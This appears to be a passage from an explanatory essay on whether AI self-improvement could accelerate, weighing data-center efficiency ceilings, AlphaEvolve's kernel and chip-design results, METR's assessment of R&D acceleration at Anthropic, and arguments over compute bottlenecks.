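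*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. Progress can be fast even below 1, because researchers may be productive for other reasons, so a company's rapid progress doesn't prove that its feedback loop sustains itself.

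### The data center's ceilings

Raising MFU from 40% to 80% doubles a site's computing once. Doubling it again the same way would take an MFU of 160%, which is impossible. Goodput and the share of chips in use can't exceed 100% either, and PUE can't fall below 1. For the illustrative 100 MW site at the start, these limits allow the following gains:

| Factor | Starting value | Limit | Largest possible gain |
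|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 times |
| Chips assigned to jobs | 95% | 100% | 1.05 times |
| Goodput | 90% | 100% | 1.11 times |
| MFU | 40% | 100% | 2.5 times |
| All four | | | 3.7 times |

An AI that ran this site perfectly would get 3.7 times as much computing from the same power and the same kind of chips. The world's AI computing grows 2.6-fold a year, so it increases by that much in about 16 months. For a site that starts with an MFU of 20%, the gain would be 7.3-fold, equal to about 25 months of growth.

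Real limits are lower. Under heavy load, an H100 slows its clock too much to reach even an MFU of 80%.

Gains also shrink well before they reach a ceiling. If AlphaEvolve made the same Gemini kernel 23% faster in every round, the training time saved would fall by about a fifth each round, because the kernel would take up less and less of the total. Cunningham and colleagues describe the general case with two processes that a company needs for the same result:

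1 ÷ overall efficiency = 1 ÷ efficiency of the first + 1 ÷ efficiency of the second

If both processes start at an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5, and unlimited improvement in the second process can raise it only to 1. They call the result a "growth spurt," in which progress speeds up while AI improves one process, then stalls until AI can improve the other. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in optimizing inference. Data center software is therefore a likely place for an early spurt.

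### Algorithms and chips have more room

Training algorithms have no comparable known limit. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, nearly 200 times the largest gain in the table. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this drop to algorithmic progress. Producing a given ability must require some minimum amount of calculation, but nobody knows what it is.

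Better chips raise the peak speed per watt, which the table holds fixed. How far chips can improve is also uncertain, and AI has begun to help design them. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit, from the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices, without changing what the circuit calculated. People had already heavily optimized the circuit, which was written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

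AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the Verilog code for a TPU circuit. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. But the software that later turns Verilog into logic gates independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. An early fix can still make the rest of the design work easier.

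A year later, in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. He didn't say whether this was the circuit with the unnecessary bits. These results show that program search can handle real circuit designs, but the announcement gives no figure for the area, power or time saved.

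### Savings that return with each new chip

Someone who expects a strong loop could reply that the ceilings leave out the larger effect. Each new chip needs new kernels, and by helping to write them, AI can save engineers months of work each time and bring the chip to full speed sooner. Novikov and colleagues give faster kernel design for new hardware as one reason for their work on Gemini, and Meta built KernelEvolve partly for the same purpose.

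This saving recurs with each new chip, but it doesn't compound. Suppose a chip starts at half its eventual speed, improves steadily to full speed over six months of software work, and is replaced after 18 months. The slow start loses a month and a half of full output. If AI cuts the six months to one, the loss falls to about a week, and the chip does roughly 8% more work over its 18 months. The next generation also does roughly 8% more work than it would have without AI, but the first chip's gain doesn't make that gain any larger.

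Designing chips faster, on the other hand, would raise the growth rate itself. If each generation doubles performance, shortening the interval between generations from 18 months to 15 raises yearly growth from 59% to 74%. Novikov and colleagues suggest that tools like AlphaEvolve could bring chips to market sooner, but they haven't measured this, and a new chip's release also depends on when factories, packaging and memory are available.

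Saving engineers' time could matter more than saving chip time if the engineers use it to develop better algorithms. How much this helps depends on what else limits their research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and METR (2026) calculated that very different situations could produce that figure. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast, but researchers spend most of the saved time on other work because code is of little use without it. In the other, the speed-up is much smaller, but researchers choose to produce far more code because extra code is so valuable.

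### What Anthropic's figures measure

The most direct evidence on AI's contribution to AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times.

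METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People still direct most of the research and use AI as an assistant.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, explains that such gains shrink on the way to overall progress because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of better models. The post put the overall speed-up at 1.15 to 1.2 times when engineering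 was 1.6 times as fast. METR's estimate has superseded those numbers, but the reasoning still explains why a 12-fold gain for individuals can go with a twofold gain for the company.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR also warned that its measure favors easily verified tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

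Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

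Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so versions of the system under study did both the investigation and the rating.

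The share of work Claude does also differs from the speed-up it produces. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

Neither estimate isolates data center efficiency. METR's measure rises whether a model improves because of better training data, a new algorithm or faster kernels, and Anthropic's index combines many kinds of research and engineering. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If large savings in Anthropic's data centers had gone into training runs, those runs' compute should have grown faster than before. This is only weak evidence that most of the acceleration came from something other than data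 center efficiency, because the savings could have gone into experiments instead.

### Would scarce compute stop a faster loop?

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production. The software loop is the quickest, because a developer can use a new algorithm as soon as it works. A new chip design has to be manufactured first, and building more factories takes years. They argue that the software loop might produce rapid acceleration without new hardware, and that adding the other two would make acceleration more likely.

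Most data center savings are part of the quick software loop, since an operator can install a new kernel or scheduling rule within days. But their maximum gain is smaller than that of any other part of that loop. Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. This loop is slower, but the efficiency of existing chips doesn't limit it.

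Researchers disagree about whether the software loop would stall for lack of compute. One argument that it would is that new ideas need experiments. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a company suddenly had unlimited AI researchers, they would have to share the same chips. For example, suppose

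research effort = 2 ÷ (1/researchers + 1/compute)

and both inputs start at 1. Unlimited researchers would then only double research effort. After that, the only way to do more research would be to get more compute.

Data center efficiency becomes more valuable in that situation. At the start, 10% more compute adds just under 5% to research effort, but once researchers are unlimited, it adds the full 10%. A company therefore has the most reason to look for efficiency gains when compute is scarce, though the ceilings still limit how many it can find.

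The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment, which a simple count of researchers leaves out.

A stronger argument for a stall concerns the algorithms themselves. Work by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version,

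capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If training compute stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

The best reply is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Developers had little reason to look for methods that work especially well on a fixed supply of chips. If compute stopped growing, developers and their AI systems would have more reason to look for such methods, and they might find more than the past record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but do not determine whether it is true.

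METR's results fit the optimistic view better than the pessimistic one. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how well it supports the forecast. Anthropic's compute was also still growing quickly, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen at a company whose compute stopped growing.

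Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to give research teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they propose cheaper versions, such as varying AI labor instead of human labor. AI companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
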